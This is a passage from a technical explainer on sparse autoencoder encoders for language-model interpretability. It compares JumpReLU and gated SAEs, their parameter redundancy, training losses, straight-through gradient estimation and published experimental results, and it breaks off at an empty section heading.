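The JumpReLU's false alarms are also larger. When the concept is absent but p is 1.1, the JumpReLU outputs 1.1, while a ReLU with a slope of 1.8 outputs 0.18. Suppose the correct output is zero when the concept is absent, and the concept is present half the time, as in the example. The JumpReLU's mean squared error over all inputs is then about 0.21, the same as that of the best ReLU with the same cut-off, which now has a slope of 1.7.

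Whether zero is the correct output depends on whether other latents reconstruct the noise. Nanda points out that firing on the noise helps the SAE reconstruct its input, since the noise is part of the input, and harms only sparsity. In a full SAE, however, the noise comes from other concepts that have their own latents. If those latents already reconstruct it, a latent that also fires strongly on it adds error. The toy example has only one latent, so it can't show whether they do.

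Nanda also suspects that most concepts are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball. For a purely binary concept, the exact magnitude would carry no information, and an encoder could output just 0 or 1. The jump is useful to the extent that magnitudes matter, and Nanda guesses that they do, because they may represent a language model's confidence that a concept applies.

The discontinuity can cause errors when researchers analyse SAEs with derivatives. Integrated gradients, for example, estimates how much an input contributed to an output by adding up derivatives along a path between two inputs. A JumpReLU with threshold θ and the shifted ReLU max(z − θ, 0) both have a derivative of 0 below θ and 1 above it, but above θ the JumpReLU's output is larger by θ. If z rises from 0 to 2.9 and θ is 2.5, the derivatives add up to 0.4, while the JumpReLU's output rises by 2.9.

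Taking many small steps along the path doesn't solve the problem, because no derivative on either side of the jump reflects the jump. Nanda explained this in the comments on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' post, and Sam Marks, who had at first thought that enough steps would work, agreed. The same problem affects tied gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, since they compute the same functions.

### Where the function and its name come from

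The JumpReLU function predates its name. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that the hidden units of regularised autoencoders tend to learn large negative biases. Their explanation resembles the motivation for gated SAEs ten years later. A hidden unit both selects which weight vectors take part in a reconstruction and supplies their coefficients, and a negative bias helps with selection but distorts the coefficients. They showed that such an autoencoder tends to learn a single point to represent each active region, much as the ReLU in the toy example is correct only at p = 2.

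Konda and colleagues' solution was an activation function called Truncated Rectified, or TRec. It outputs w · x if w · x is above θ and zero otherwise, with no bias. This is a tied gated latent with ρ = 1, b_mag = 0 and b_gate = −θ. The threshold gets no gradient, so they chose it by hand, using 1.0 for every hidden unit in most experiments. They trained to minimise only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.

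Konda and colleagues evaluated the learned features by using them to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, without giving the classifier any information about which pixels are neighbours. After fine-tuning, a TRec network reached 64.1% accuracy, which they believed was a record for this version of the task. They also tried a two-sided variant that passes both strongly positive and strongly negative values unchanged. This variant is an early relative of the signed latents in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which have learned thresholds.

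The name JumpReLU came five years after TRec. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) introduced it in *JumpReLU* to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to cause a wrong classification. They replaced the ReLUs of a trained network with z · H(z − κ), where κ is the "jump value", because they thought small positive signals carry much of the disturbance. This requires no retraining, only choosing κ on validation data to trade some accuracy on clean images for robustness.

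In one test on CIFAR-10, Erichson and colleagues replaced ReLU with JumpReLU in a network already trained on adversarial examples, which raised its accuracy under attack from 60.4% to 70.3%. The attacker had designed the images against the ReLU version without knowing about the change, so this result gives little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who knew.

Konda and colleagues trained with the threshold, then replaced it with an ordinary ReLU to classify images, because they considered sparsity harmful after training. Erichson and colleagues added the threshold only after training. An SAE needs it both during and after training, because its purpose is to describe each activation sparsely. It also needs a separate threshold for each latent, and choosing 131,072 of them by hand is impractical.

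### One parameter more than the function needs

A JumpReLU encoder has one weight vector, one bias and one threshold per latent. A tied gated encoder has one weight vector, two biases and one rescaling parameter per latent. For M latents and inputs with n entries, the JumpReLU encoder therefore has nM + 2M parameters and the tied gated encoder has nM + 3M. The decoder adds nM + n parameters to each.

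| Encoder | Parameters | With n = 512 and M = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | nM + M | 67,239,936 |
| JumpReLU | nM + 2M | 67,371,008 |
| Tied gated | nM + 3M | 67,502,080 |
| Untied gated | 2nM + 2M | 134,479,872 |

The tied gated encoder has M more parameters than the JumpReLU encoder, about 0.2% of the total in this example, but it can't compute any additional functions. One parameter per latent must therefore be redundant.

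To find it, multiply w_gate and b_gate by any positive number c and divide ρ by c. The gate condition becomes

c (w_gate · v + b_gate) > 0

which is true for the same inputs as before. The magnitude direction is (ρ/c)(c w_gate) = ρ w_gate, also as before, and b_mag hasn't changed. The latent's output is therefore the same for every input. In the running example, c = 10 gives a gate direction ten times as long, a gate bias of −10 and ρ = 0.2. The threshold is 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5, as it was.

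Choosing c = ρ makes the new rescaling parameter equal to 1, so fixing ρ at 1 for every latent would not reduce the set of functions the encoder can compute.

No further parameter is redundant as long as θ is positive and the latent's direction is not zero. Above the threshold, the output is w_mag · v + b_mag, so the slope and offset of the function determine w_mag and b_mag. The height of the jump determines θ. Each latent therefore has n + 2 independent parameters, the same number as in the JumpReLU encoder. If θ is negative, changing b_gate also has no effect on the output until the change is large enough to create a jump.

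*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* similarly gives each latent separate thresholds for positive and negative activations, but one can replace both with their average and shift the gate bias to compensate. With thresholds of 3 and 1 and no gate bias, a latent is active when its gate pre-activation is above 3 or below −1. A threshold of 2 on both sides and a gate bias of −1 make it active for the same inputs. The replacement also leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged, so the extra threshold can affect only how training proceeds.

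Rescaling a gated latent does change the training loss. From the proof, z − θ = ρ π_gate, so the gate pre-activation is

π_gate = (z − θ)/ρ

The L1 penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction both use the positive part of this quantity. This positive part is z soft-thresholded and then divided by ρ, while the latent's output is z hard-thresholded. In the running example, the penalty at a projection of 1.2 is 0.2λ. Rescaling by c = 10 raises the penalty to 2λ but leaves the output at 2.9.

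The equivalence therefore applies only to the forward pass, meaning the outputs that an encoder with given parameters computes from its inputs. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise call tied gated SAEs "mathematically equivalent" to JumpReLU SAEs but note that the two have different training losses.

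## If the two encoders compute the same functions, why can training give different results?

Two of the three terms in the gated loss use the gate pre-activation, which depends on the magnitude pre-activation z, the threshold θ and the rescaling factor ρ:

π_gate = (z − θ)/ρ

The loss therefore changes with ρ, even though the outputs for a given z and θ do not. A JumpReLU SAE has no gate pre-activations, so it needs a different loss that trains θ in some other way.

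### Two activations from one projection

When θ is positive, a tied gated latent produces two numbers during training:

h = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

a = (z − θ)/ρ if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The first is z after hard thresholding, and it is the latent's output. The second is z after soft thresholding, divided by ρ, and only the training loss uses it. In these terms, the loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use for gated SAEs is

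‖x − x̂(h)‖² + λ Σ aᵢ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(a)‖²

The sum runs over latents. The penalty applies to the soft activations, while the main reconstruction uses the hard ones. A latent's soft and hard activations come from the same direction and are nonzero for the same inputs.

Gradient descent does not minimise this loss, because the gradient of the main term leaves out the jump in error when a gate opens or closes. Take the one-latent SAE with a correct decoder, λ = 1 and a true value of 0.4. Suppose the gate is barely open, with a just above 0 and h = 0.4. The main error is 0 and the auxiliary error is about 0.16, so the loss is about 0.16. The gradient with respect to a is λ − 2(0.4 − a), or about 0.2, so training lowers a and the gate closes. The main error then jumps to 0.16, and the loss doubles to about 0.32. If the gradient included that jump, it would push training to open the gate for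 weak activations too, and the SAE would be less sparse.

### What the rescaling parameter does during training

Because a and h share a direction, r_mag (the logarithm of ρ) is the only parameter that lets one rise faster than the other. This can be useful when latents overlap.

Suppose two latents have unit-length decoder columns d₁ and d₂ with a dot product of 0.5, and λ is 1.2. The data consist of three equally common inputs: 2d₁, 2d₂ and 4d₁ + 4d₂. The first latent should output 2, 0 and 4 on them.

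On the input 2d₁, the penalty lowers the first latent's soft activation by λ/2 = 0.6, to 1.4. On 4d₁ + 4d₂, both latents fall short, and because they overlap, each one's shortfall adds to the error along the other's direction. A shortfall of 0.4 in each therefore balances the penalty, and the first latent's soft activation is 3.6. From the first input to the second, a has to rise by 2.2 while h rises by 2, which is possible with ρ = 2/2.2, or about 0.91.

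With ρ fixed at 1, a and h must rise by the same amount. At the best compromise, 2.1, the latent outputs 1.94 and 4.04 instead of 2 and 4. The error is small, and removing r_mag also did only slight harm in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiments.

### The L0 loss and its missing gradient

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ Σ H(zᵢ − θᵢ)

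Here fᵢ = zᵢ H(zᵢ − θᵢ) is the JumpReLU's output and H is the step function. The second term is λ times the number of active latents, which averages to L0. The loss has no auxiliary term and uses no second set of activations.

The threshold θ appears only inside step functions, so it gets no ordinary gradient. If z is 2.9, raising θ from 2.5 changes neither the output nor the count of active latents until θ reaches 2.9, when the latent switches off and the loss jumps.

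The loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly, because different inputs reach the jump at different values of θ. We can find its gradient by raising one latent's θ by a small amount δ, which switches the latent off for inputs whose z lies between θ and θ + δ. The share of such inputs is p(θ)δ, where p is the probability density of z.

Each of these inputs saves λ, because one fewer latent is active. But the reconstruction also loses a contribution of about θd, where d is the latent's decoder column. Write e for the error that remains when the latent is off. The squared error goes from ‖e − θd‖² to ‖e‖², an increase of

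2θ d·e − θ²‖d‖²

Averaging over the inputs at the threshold and dividing by δ gives

gradient = (E[2θ d·e − θ²‖d‖² | z = θ] − λ) p(θ)

The expectation is the average amount by which the latent's weakest activations reduce the squared error. Training raises the threshold θ and removes these activations if the reduction is less than λ, or lowers θ and admits weaker ones if it is more, until the reduction equals λ.

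For example, suppose a single latent has a correct decoder of length one and a true value g spread evenly between 0 and 2, so p = 1/2. If z = g, an activation at the threshold reduces the error by θ². The gradient is (θ² − λ)/2, which is zero at θ = √λ. For λ = 1, the average loss falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 2/3 at θ = 1, then rises to 4/3 at θ = 2.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

Training sees only a finite batch of inputs, and almost none of them lies exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the inputs in a narrow window of width ε around θ. Statisticians estimate probability densities in the same way, a method called kernel density estimation. The kernel K is a function that sets how much weight each input gets, and for N inputs the estimate is

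(1/Nε) Σ (2θ d·(x − x̂) − λ) K((z − θ)/ε)

With a rectangular kernel, K is 1 for inputs within ε/2 of the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The error x − x̂ is now the SAE's actual error, with the latent on for inputs just above θ and off for those just below. Averaging over both sides gives nearly the same result as the expression with e.

In the example with g between 0 and 2, let λ = 1 and θ = 0.5. The exact gradient is −0.375. In a batch of 4,000 inputs, about 200 fall in a window of width 0.1 around the threshold. The error is 0 just above the threshold and about 0.5 just below it, and averaging over the window gives a gradient estimate of about −0.381. A window of width 0.001 would remove nearly all of this bias but contain only about two inputs, so the estimate would vary a lot between batches.

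In code, this takes two substitute derivatives:

derivative of H(z − θ) with respect to θ: −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

derivative of the JumpReLU with respect to θ: −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

These formulas are the straight-through estimators (STEs). The forward pass still uses the real step, and the software substitutes the formulas only when it computes gradients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the kernel estimate above, so the STE here estimates a gradient that exists, whereas STEs are often only a convenient trick.

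Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the language model's activations to a mean squared length of one and used ε = 0.001. Other common kernels gave similar results. They also used the method to train SAEs with a penalty on the squared relative difference between the number of active latents and a chosen target, and the resulting L0 was close to the target.

In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty trains only the threshold θ, so the encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder are trained by the reconstruction error alone. In a tied gated SAE, the L1 penalty acts directly on the directions that the magnitude path uses.

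Using substitute derivatives only for the threshold is partly a choice. Lowering a latent's encoder bias switches it off on some inputs, just as raising θ does, so the average loss has a similar gradient for the encoder's other parameters that backpropagation misses. Senthooran Rajamanoharan wrote in a forum comment that the team had tried adding substitute derivatives for these parameters too, but that this worked less well.

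### Where the two losses agree

If latents do not overlap, the gated loss and the L0 loss lead to the same encoders. This follows from the two formulas, not from experiments.

Suppose the decoder columns dᵢ are orthonormal and each centred input is a sum of these columns with nonnegative coefficients gᵢ. The squared error then splits into one term per latent, and an encoder can recover each gᵢ exactly by taking the dot product of the centred input with dᵢ.

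Under the gated loss, each latent then behaves like the one-latent SAE described earlier, which outputs g when g is above λ/2 and 0 otherwise. The parameters that do this are w_gate = d, b_gate = −λ/2, b_mag = 0 and r_mag = 0. Since ρ = 1 works for every latent, the rescaling parameter is unnecessary here.

Switching the latent off adds g² to the L0 loss and switching it on adds λ, so the latent should output g when g is above √λ.

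| | Gated loss | L0 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an active latent | g | g |
| Threshold | λ/2 | √λ |
| Threshold when λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| λ that gives a threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The same λ gives different thresholds under the two losses, but each loss can produce any positive threshold. Training SAEs over a range of λ values would therefore give the same encoders with both losses, and the same trade-off curve between L0 and loss recovered.

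### The same thresholds from proximal operators

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, reach these two kinds of thresholding from the theory of sparse coding, the problem of finding sparse coefficients for a given dictionary. They use the proximal operator, which takes a point u and a cost function r and returns

the v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + r(v)

The result is a compromise between staying close to u and keeping the penalty low. Zhu and colleagues prove that common SAE activation functions are proximal operators of different penalties. If v cannot be negative, a penalty of λ times the sum of its entries gives a ReLU shifted by λ (soft thresholding). A penalty of λ for each non-zero entry gives a JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ). A limit of k non-zero entries, with no other penalty, gives TopK.

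For JumpReLU with a positive u, the best non-zero v is u itself, which gives a loss of λ, while v = 0 gives a loss of u²/2. The two are equal at u = √(2λ). Because of the factor of one half, a penalty of λ here corresponds to 2λ in the SAE losses, so the thresholds there are λ/2 for L1 and √λ for L0, as in the orthonormal calculation.

In a tied gated SAE with ρ = 1, the soft activations are thus the proximal operator of an L1 penalty, and the outputs are the proximal operator of an L0 penalty with the same threshold. The L1 penalty sets this threshold during training, and the encoder then applies it as the L0 penalty would.

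Zhu and colleagues also derive the encoder's linear map. Proximal gradient descent, a standard algorithm for sparse coding, alternates a gradient step on the reconstruction error with a proximal operator. If the coefficients start at zero and the step size is one, the first round multiplies the centred input by the transposed decoder and applies the activation function. An SAE encoder does the same, except that it learns its own weights instead of using the transposed decoder.

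One round gives the exact answer when the columns are orthonormal, but overlapping columns require more rounds because each coefficient depends on the others. An SAE encoder has only one round, so its learned weights have to compensate for the missing rounds as well as possible. The lemma covers only the activation function for given pre-activations, not which weights the encoder learns under each loss.

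### Noise and overlapping latents

In real SAEs, other concepts add noise to each latent's projection, and the two losses then set different thresholds. If the other latents stay fixed and do not overlap with the one being trained, then when gated training settles, z and the gate pre-activation are both linear fits to the correct outputs over the same inputs, except that the penalty lowers the gate pre-activation by λ/2. Their slopes are equal, so ρ is 1 and the threshold θ is λ/2. Noise can change the fit and therefore z, but not the gap between z and the gate pre-activation.

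Under the L0 loss, the trained threshold θ depends on how noisy the activations at θ are. Suppose a quarter of them are false, meaning the correct output is zero, and the rest are accurate. A true activation reduces the squared error by θ², and a false one raises it by θ². The average reduction is ¾θ² − ¼θ² = θ²/2, which equals the penalty λ at θ = √(2λ). For λ = 0.25, the threshold is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a latent without false activations. If half of the activations at the threshold are false, they don't reduce the error on average, and training raises θ until the activations there are more reliable.

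The L0 loss can therefore give a noisy latent a higher threshold than a clean one at the same λ. In the gated loss, raising λ to suppress the noisy latent's false activations also raises the clean latent's threshold.

Overlap between latents changes the gated thresholds too. In the earlier two-latent example, λ/2 is 0.6, but the gate pre-activation that fits both inputs is 1.1z − 0.8, which gives θ = 0.73. A latent's threshold depends on which other latents usually fire with it. In general, training stops changing b_gate when the auxiliary reconstruction falls short by λ/2 along the latent's direction, averaged over all the inputs that open the gate. It stops changing a JumpReLU threshold when activations at that threshold reduce the error by λ. With orthonormal latents, both conditions hold on every relevant input, but with overlapping latents, no single conversion between the two values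 of λ works for all latents.

The L1 penalty can also open a gate for an absent concept, because shrinkage makes the other latents' activations too small and an extra latent can make up part of the difference. The L0 loss doesn't cause shrinkage, so if two latents already reconstruct an input exactly, a third active latent adds both error and λ to the loss.

The L0 loss does better in these calculations, but they assume that training reaches the best threshold. An STE with a narrow window gives θ a gradient only from the few inputs whose pre-activations are near θ. The gated loss trains b_gate on every input that opens the gate, so the gradient is less accurate but comes from many more inputs.

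### Is a gated SAE a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 loss?

A forum reader asked Rajamanoharan whether the gains of JumpReLU SAEs came from the activation function or the L0 penalty, and suggested replacing each in turn. Rajamanoharan answered that replacing the JumpReLU with a ReLU would leave no threshold for the STE to train, so the SAE would in effect have no sparsity penalty. Replacing L0 with L1 gave worse trade-off curves. Rajamanoharan could not remember whether these curves were above or below those of gated SAEs, but they were not significantly better.

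Rajamanoharan added that gated SAEs "basically approximate JumpReLU SAEs with a L1 loss". This is a useful approximation of how gated SAEs select latents. But an L1 penalty on a JumpReLU's outputs would bring shrinkage back, because the decoder uses those outputs.

In the orthonormal case, an L1 penalty on the output would remove the jump. An active latent with true value g would output g − λ/2, and the loss would be (g − λ/2)² lower than if the latent were off. Because this difference is positive for even the smallest output, the STE would keep lowering θ towards zero, leaving a ReLU with soft thresholding. The gated SAE avoids this because its loss penalises a, while its output is h.

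### Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a different way to train the same kind of encoder. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, keep the JumpReLU and the STE but replace the L0 penalty with

λ_S Σ tanh(4 fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each strong activation adds about λ_S to the loss, much as it would under an L0 penalty. Unlike a step function, tanh has a nonzero slope. For a decoder column of length one, the slope of tanh(4f) is 3.4 at f = 0.1, 0.28 at f = 0.5 and 0.005 at f = 1. The penalty therefore pushes weak activations down and barely shrinks strong ones, while an L1 penalty pushes equally on both. Because of the factor ‖dᵢ‖, rescaling a latent does not change the penalty.

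Conerly and colleagues say they let gradients flow to all of the model's parameters, not only the thresholds. They use the ordinary derivative of the JumpReLU with respect to its input, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below, so the sparsity penalty's gradient reaches the encoder weights and biases through the slope of tanh whenever a latent is active. The gradient also reaches the decoder through ‖dᵢ‖.

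| Loss | What trains the threshold | Does the sparsity penalty train the encoder directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | L1 penalty and auxiliary reconstruction through b_gate, main reconstruction through b_mag, all three through r_mag or the shared directions | Yes |
| JumpReLU with L0 | Reconstruction error and L0 penalty, through the STE | No |
| Anthropic's JumpReLU | Reconstruction error, tanh penalty and a loss for inactive latents | Yes |

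The loss for inactive latents is meant to prevent dead latents, which almost never fire. It adds a small penalty that depends on how far a latent falls below its threshold. Without this penalty, a latent whose pre-activations never come near its threshold could stay dead, because an STE gives it no gradient.

Conerly and colleagues also use a much wider kernel, with ε = 2. They scale their data differently, to an average length of √n for vectors with n entries. For n = 4,096, the earlier recipe's ε of 0.001 would be about 0.064 on this scale, so their kernel is about 30 times as wide. The wider kernel makes the gradient estimate more biased but lets far more inputs contribute to it.

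Training starts with about 10,000 latents active on each input, and λ_S rises from zero to its final value over the entire run. In *Jumping Ahead*, λ reached its final value after 40 million of 8 billion training tokens. Conerly and colleagues say they have not extensively tested all of these choices and ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

### Independent tests of the recipe

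Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the recipe on artificial data with 50 known, perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, an average of 11 of which were active at once. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with a range of penalty coefficients and found that L0 stayed close to 11 over much of that range. We would expect this for an isolated latent if true activations are well separated from noise, because many different thresholds would then select the same inputs.

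Finding the right L0 matters because the wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso forced an SAE to use only 5 latents per input on the same data. After training, its squared error was 2.73, while an SAE with the true features and the same limit had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together into single latents.

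They also varied L0 during training. SAEs that started with 20 active latents and ended with 11 learned the correct features, but SAEs that started with 2 and ended with 11 kept many incorrect ones. These were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so this isn't a direct test of Anthropic's recipe. But it gives a reason to start with many active latents and increase the penalty slowly, as that recipe does.

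According to a forum post about these experiments, the original JumpReLU recipe was much harder to use than Anthropic's. It typically needed about 2 billion training tokens, L0 barely fell during the first billion, and it never worked on artificial data. Anthropic's version worked without such long training, including on artificial data. This is one user's experience, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did train their SAEs successfully with 8 billion tokens. Still, both recipes use the same encoder, so the difference must come from training.

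Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then compared Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2b, using a billion tokens. They evaluated the SAEs with sparse probing, which measures how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents, here 16. The two did about equally well at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds explain this. After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all its latents, which can be too low for some and too high for others. A JumpReLU SAE can keep each latent's threshold near its best value even when the average L0 is high. The comparison covers a single layer and changes the training loss along with the activation function, so it can't isolate the effect of the thresholds. It also leaves out gated SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each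 latent as well.

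## What did removing or adding encoder parameters change in experiments?

A tied gated encoder has two more parameters per latent than a ReLU encoder, and untying it adds nearly a whole second weight matrix. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested both additions by comparing tied gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs on three language models, then retraining the gated SAE on the smallest model with one part changed at a time.

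### Gated and ReLU SAEs on three language models

The smallest model, GELU-1L, has a single layer, and its SAEs reconstruct the neuron activations in the MLP, the fully connected part of a transformer layer. For the larger models, the team chose five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B. At each layer, they trained separate SAEs on the output of the MLP, the output of the attention heads, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its results. Including GELU-1L, this makes 28 sites, and at each one they trained several SAEs of both types with different values of λ.

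To keep training compute equal, the ReLU SAEs had 50% more latents than the gated SAEs, or 196,608 against 131,072 for Gemma-7B. (One sentence in the paper's appendix swaps these numbers, but the result tables and a figure caption match the order given here.) Each latent has its own encoder and decoder weights, so the ReLU SAEs also had about 50% more parameters in total. The team chose the learning rate by tuning ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L and used the same value for every gated SAE, so it did not favour the gated SAEs either.

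The tables contain several pairs with almost the same loss recovered:

| Site | SAE | Latents | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | Gated | 131,072 | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.997 |
| | ReLU | 196,608 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.879 |
| Gemma-7B, attention output, layer 20 | Gated | 131,072 | 14.8 | 85.85% | 1.003 |
| | ReLU | 196,608 | 32.6 | 85.95% | 0.802 |
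| Pythia-2.8B, attention output, layer 16 | Gated | 32,768 | 20.8 | 81.80% | 0.993 |
| | ReLU | 196,608 | 63.0 | 81.78% | 0.868 |

In the first pair, the gated SAE needs fewer than half as many active latents for the same result. Dead latents don't explain this, because the ReLU SAE has more live latents (174,000 against 128,000), even though about 88% of its latents are alive, compared with 97% of the gated SAE's. In the Pythia pair, the ReLU SAE has six times as many latents as the gated SAE and uses three times as many on each input.

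The γ column shows the shrinkage. Multiplying all of the first ReLU SAE's reconstructions by 1/0.879, an increase of about 14%, would minimise its squared error. The second ReLU SAE would need an increase of 25%, while the gated SAEs need almost no correction.

Loss recovered can be compared only between SAEs at the same site, because it is measured relative to how much the loss rises when that site is zeroed. Zeroing Gemma's residual stream at layer 20 raises the model's loss by 17, while zeroing the attention output there raises it by only 0.03. The gated SAE for the residual stream therefore raises the loss far more (by 0.49) than the one for the attention output (by 0.004), even though its loss recovered is higher (97% versus 86%).

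At some sites the gap is larger but harder to interpret. On Gemma's residual stream at layer 6, a gated SAE with an L0 of 4.3 matched a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 25.4, both at about 98% loss recovered. Only 39% of the ReLU SAE's latents were alive, so much of its extra width was unused. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few patterns separating the runs that lost many latents from those that didn't. Part of the advantage at such sites may come from gated SAEs being easier to train rather than from what their encoders can compute.

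The paper's main text reports that gated SAEs had the better trade-off curve at every site. An appendix notes an exception at one of Gemma's MLP or residual sites, which the tables suggest is the MLP output at layer 27. There, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 20.5 recovered 95.1% of the loss, and a gated SAE with an L0 of 20.3 recovered 94.1%. At most 6% of the latents in either SAE were alive.

We can't learn much about either type from the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma. A ReLU SAE with an L0 of zero, which always outputs the same vector, scored 121% there. The team traced this to their data, which differed from the text Gemma was trained on. On that data, replacing this attention output with its average improved the model's predictions.

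#### How noisy are these results?

The trade-off curves have no error bars, because repeating every run would have taken too much compute. However, the tables include a few runs with identical listed settings. Three such gated SAEs on Gemma's layer-20 residual stream had L0 values between 28.0 and 29.3 and recovered between 98.53% and 98.62% of the loss. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 27.8 recovered 97.15%, so the gap between the two types is about fifteen times the spread among the three gated runs.

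Weaker penalties gave less stable results. Two gated SAEs at layer 13 with the same small λ had L0 values of 97 and 146. Four gated runs for Gemma have a negative L0 in the tables, which is impossible, and all four used the weakest penalty at their site. γ is also unreliable for runs that went wrong. One ReLU SAE with 9% of its latents alive had a γ of 2.18, and one gated SAE with a very weak penalty had a γ of 2.56. These problems don't affect the matched pairs above, but they make the ends of the curves less reliable.

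#### Are gated latents easier to interpret?

To test whether people could understand the latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked raters to judge 342 randomly chosen latents from Pythia and Gemma SAEs without knowing which type of SAE each came from. Each rater was one of the paper's authors or a colleague of theirs. They looked for an explanation of each latent's behaviour and marked the latent as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0).

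Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher than ReLU latents on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = .060, slightly above the usual .05 threshold. The difference came mostly from MLP outputs, where gated latents scored 0.40 points higher. On the residual stream, ReLU latents scored slightly higher. The results show no sign that the gain in sparsity makes latents harder to understand, but the study is too small to establish that gated latents are better.

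### Three ablations on a one-layer model

The benchmark changes the encoder and the training loss together, so it can't show which parts matter. For that, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran ablations, in which they changed one part of the gated SAE and trained it again. All of them use the MLP neurons of GELU-1L. With M latents and n inputs, the three changes compare as follows:

| Change to the tied gated SAE | Encoder parameters | Functions the encoder can compute | Effect on the trade-off curve |
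|---|---|---|---|
| Remove r_mag | M fewer | The same | Slightly worse |
| Untie the two directions | nM − M more | More | Slightly worse |
| Let the auxiliary term train the decoder | The same | The same | Worse |

Removing r_mag sets ρ to 1 for every latent, so the gate and magnitude pre-activations can differ only by a constant. Since r_mag is redundant in the trained encoder, this ablation isolates its effect on training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the parameter helps somewhat but isn't essential.

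**Untying the directions** is the only one of the three changes that lets the encoder compute new functions, such as the corner-shaped latent described earlier. It also stops the L1 penalty from affecting the directions that measure magnitude. The curve got slightly worse, although either effect might have improved the SAE.

A tied encoder is a special case of an untied one, so an untied SAE could in principle reach every point on the tied SAE's curve. The untied SAE's shortfall must therefore come from training, unless it is noise.

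The training loss gives one reason why untying might not help. For a latent that doesn't overlap with the others, the gate and magnitude paths are both linear fits to the same outputs over the same inputs, except that the penalty lowers the gate's targets by λ/2. Subtracting a constant changes a fit's bias but not its direction, so an untied latent learns the same direction twice, once for each path.

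This calculation doesn't cover overlapping latents, whose best gate and magnitude directions can differ. It also applies only to the gated loss, so a different loss might make better use of the second direction. Still, it makes the ablation result less surprising, because in the simplest case using the extra weights doesn't lower the loss, even though they can represent more functions.

No later study appears to have repeated the untied ablation. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* includes a different experiment, in which tying the separate scales for a latent's positive and negative activations changed almost nothing.

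**Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder** changes only which gradients the decoder receives, so it learns partly from the gate path's shrunken activations. The number of parameters and the functions that the encoder can compute stay the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the drops in performance from the other two changes slight, but not the drop from this one. They take this drop as evidence that the L1 penalty should affect only the parameters that decide which latents are active.

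These ablations are weaker evidence than the benchmark because they cover one site in a one-layer model, and the paper shows the results only as curves, without numbers or repeated runs. Where the effect is slight, as with r_mag and untying, another run might reverse the order. Repeats would have taken the least time on GELU-1L, where an SAE took about 7 hours to train, compared with up to 47 hours for Gemma. The untied result is evidence against a large benefit from separate directions on GELU-1L, but it doesn't rule out a small benefit there or a larger one in a bigger model.

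### Correcting only the magnitudes

If ReLU SAEs fell behind only because of shrinkage, correcting their magnitudes after training would be enough. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this with a method they call "baseline + rescale & shift". They trained ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L with as many latents as the gated SAEs and froze all their weights. They then trained two new numbers for each latent, a scale ρ and a shift s. If π is the frozen encoder's pre-activation, the corrected latent outputs

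ReLU(ρπ + s) if π is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

This is a tied gated latent whose gate is the original ReLU encoder, so for positive s it is also a JumpReLU with threshold s.

In the one-latent example with λ = 1, a ReLU SAE outputs 0.2 and 1.5 when the true values are 0.7 and 2. Setting ρ = 1 and s = 0.5 corrects both values, which scaling alone, as in Wright and Sharkey's remedy, could not do.

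The correction removed the shrinkage on GELU-1L but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAEs, even though it gave the trained ReLU SAE's encoder the same form and number of parameters as a gated one. Most of the benefit therefore depends on having the extra parameters, and the gated loss, during training. Gao and colleagues used a more powerful correction, searching for the best activations on each input separately, but it also closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

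Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that gated SAEs learn better encoder and decoder directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also associates most of the gain with better directions. But the experiment also froze the encoder biases, which set the threshold at which each latent switches on. A negative shift can switch off a weakly active latent, but no choice of ρ and s can switch on a latent that the ReLU encoder left inactive. The remaining gap may therefore come from better directions, better thresholds or both.

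### Comparing only the dictionaries

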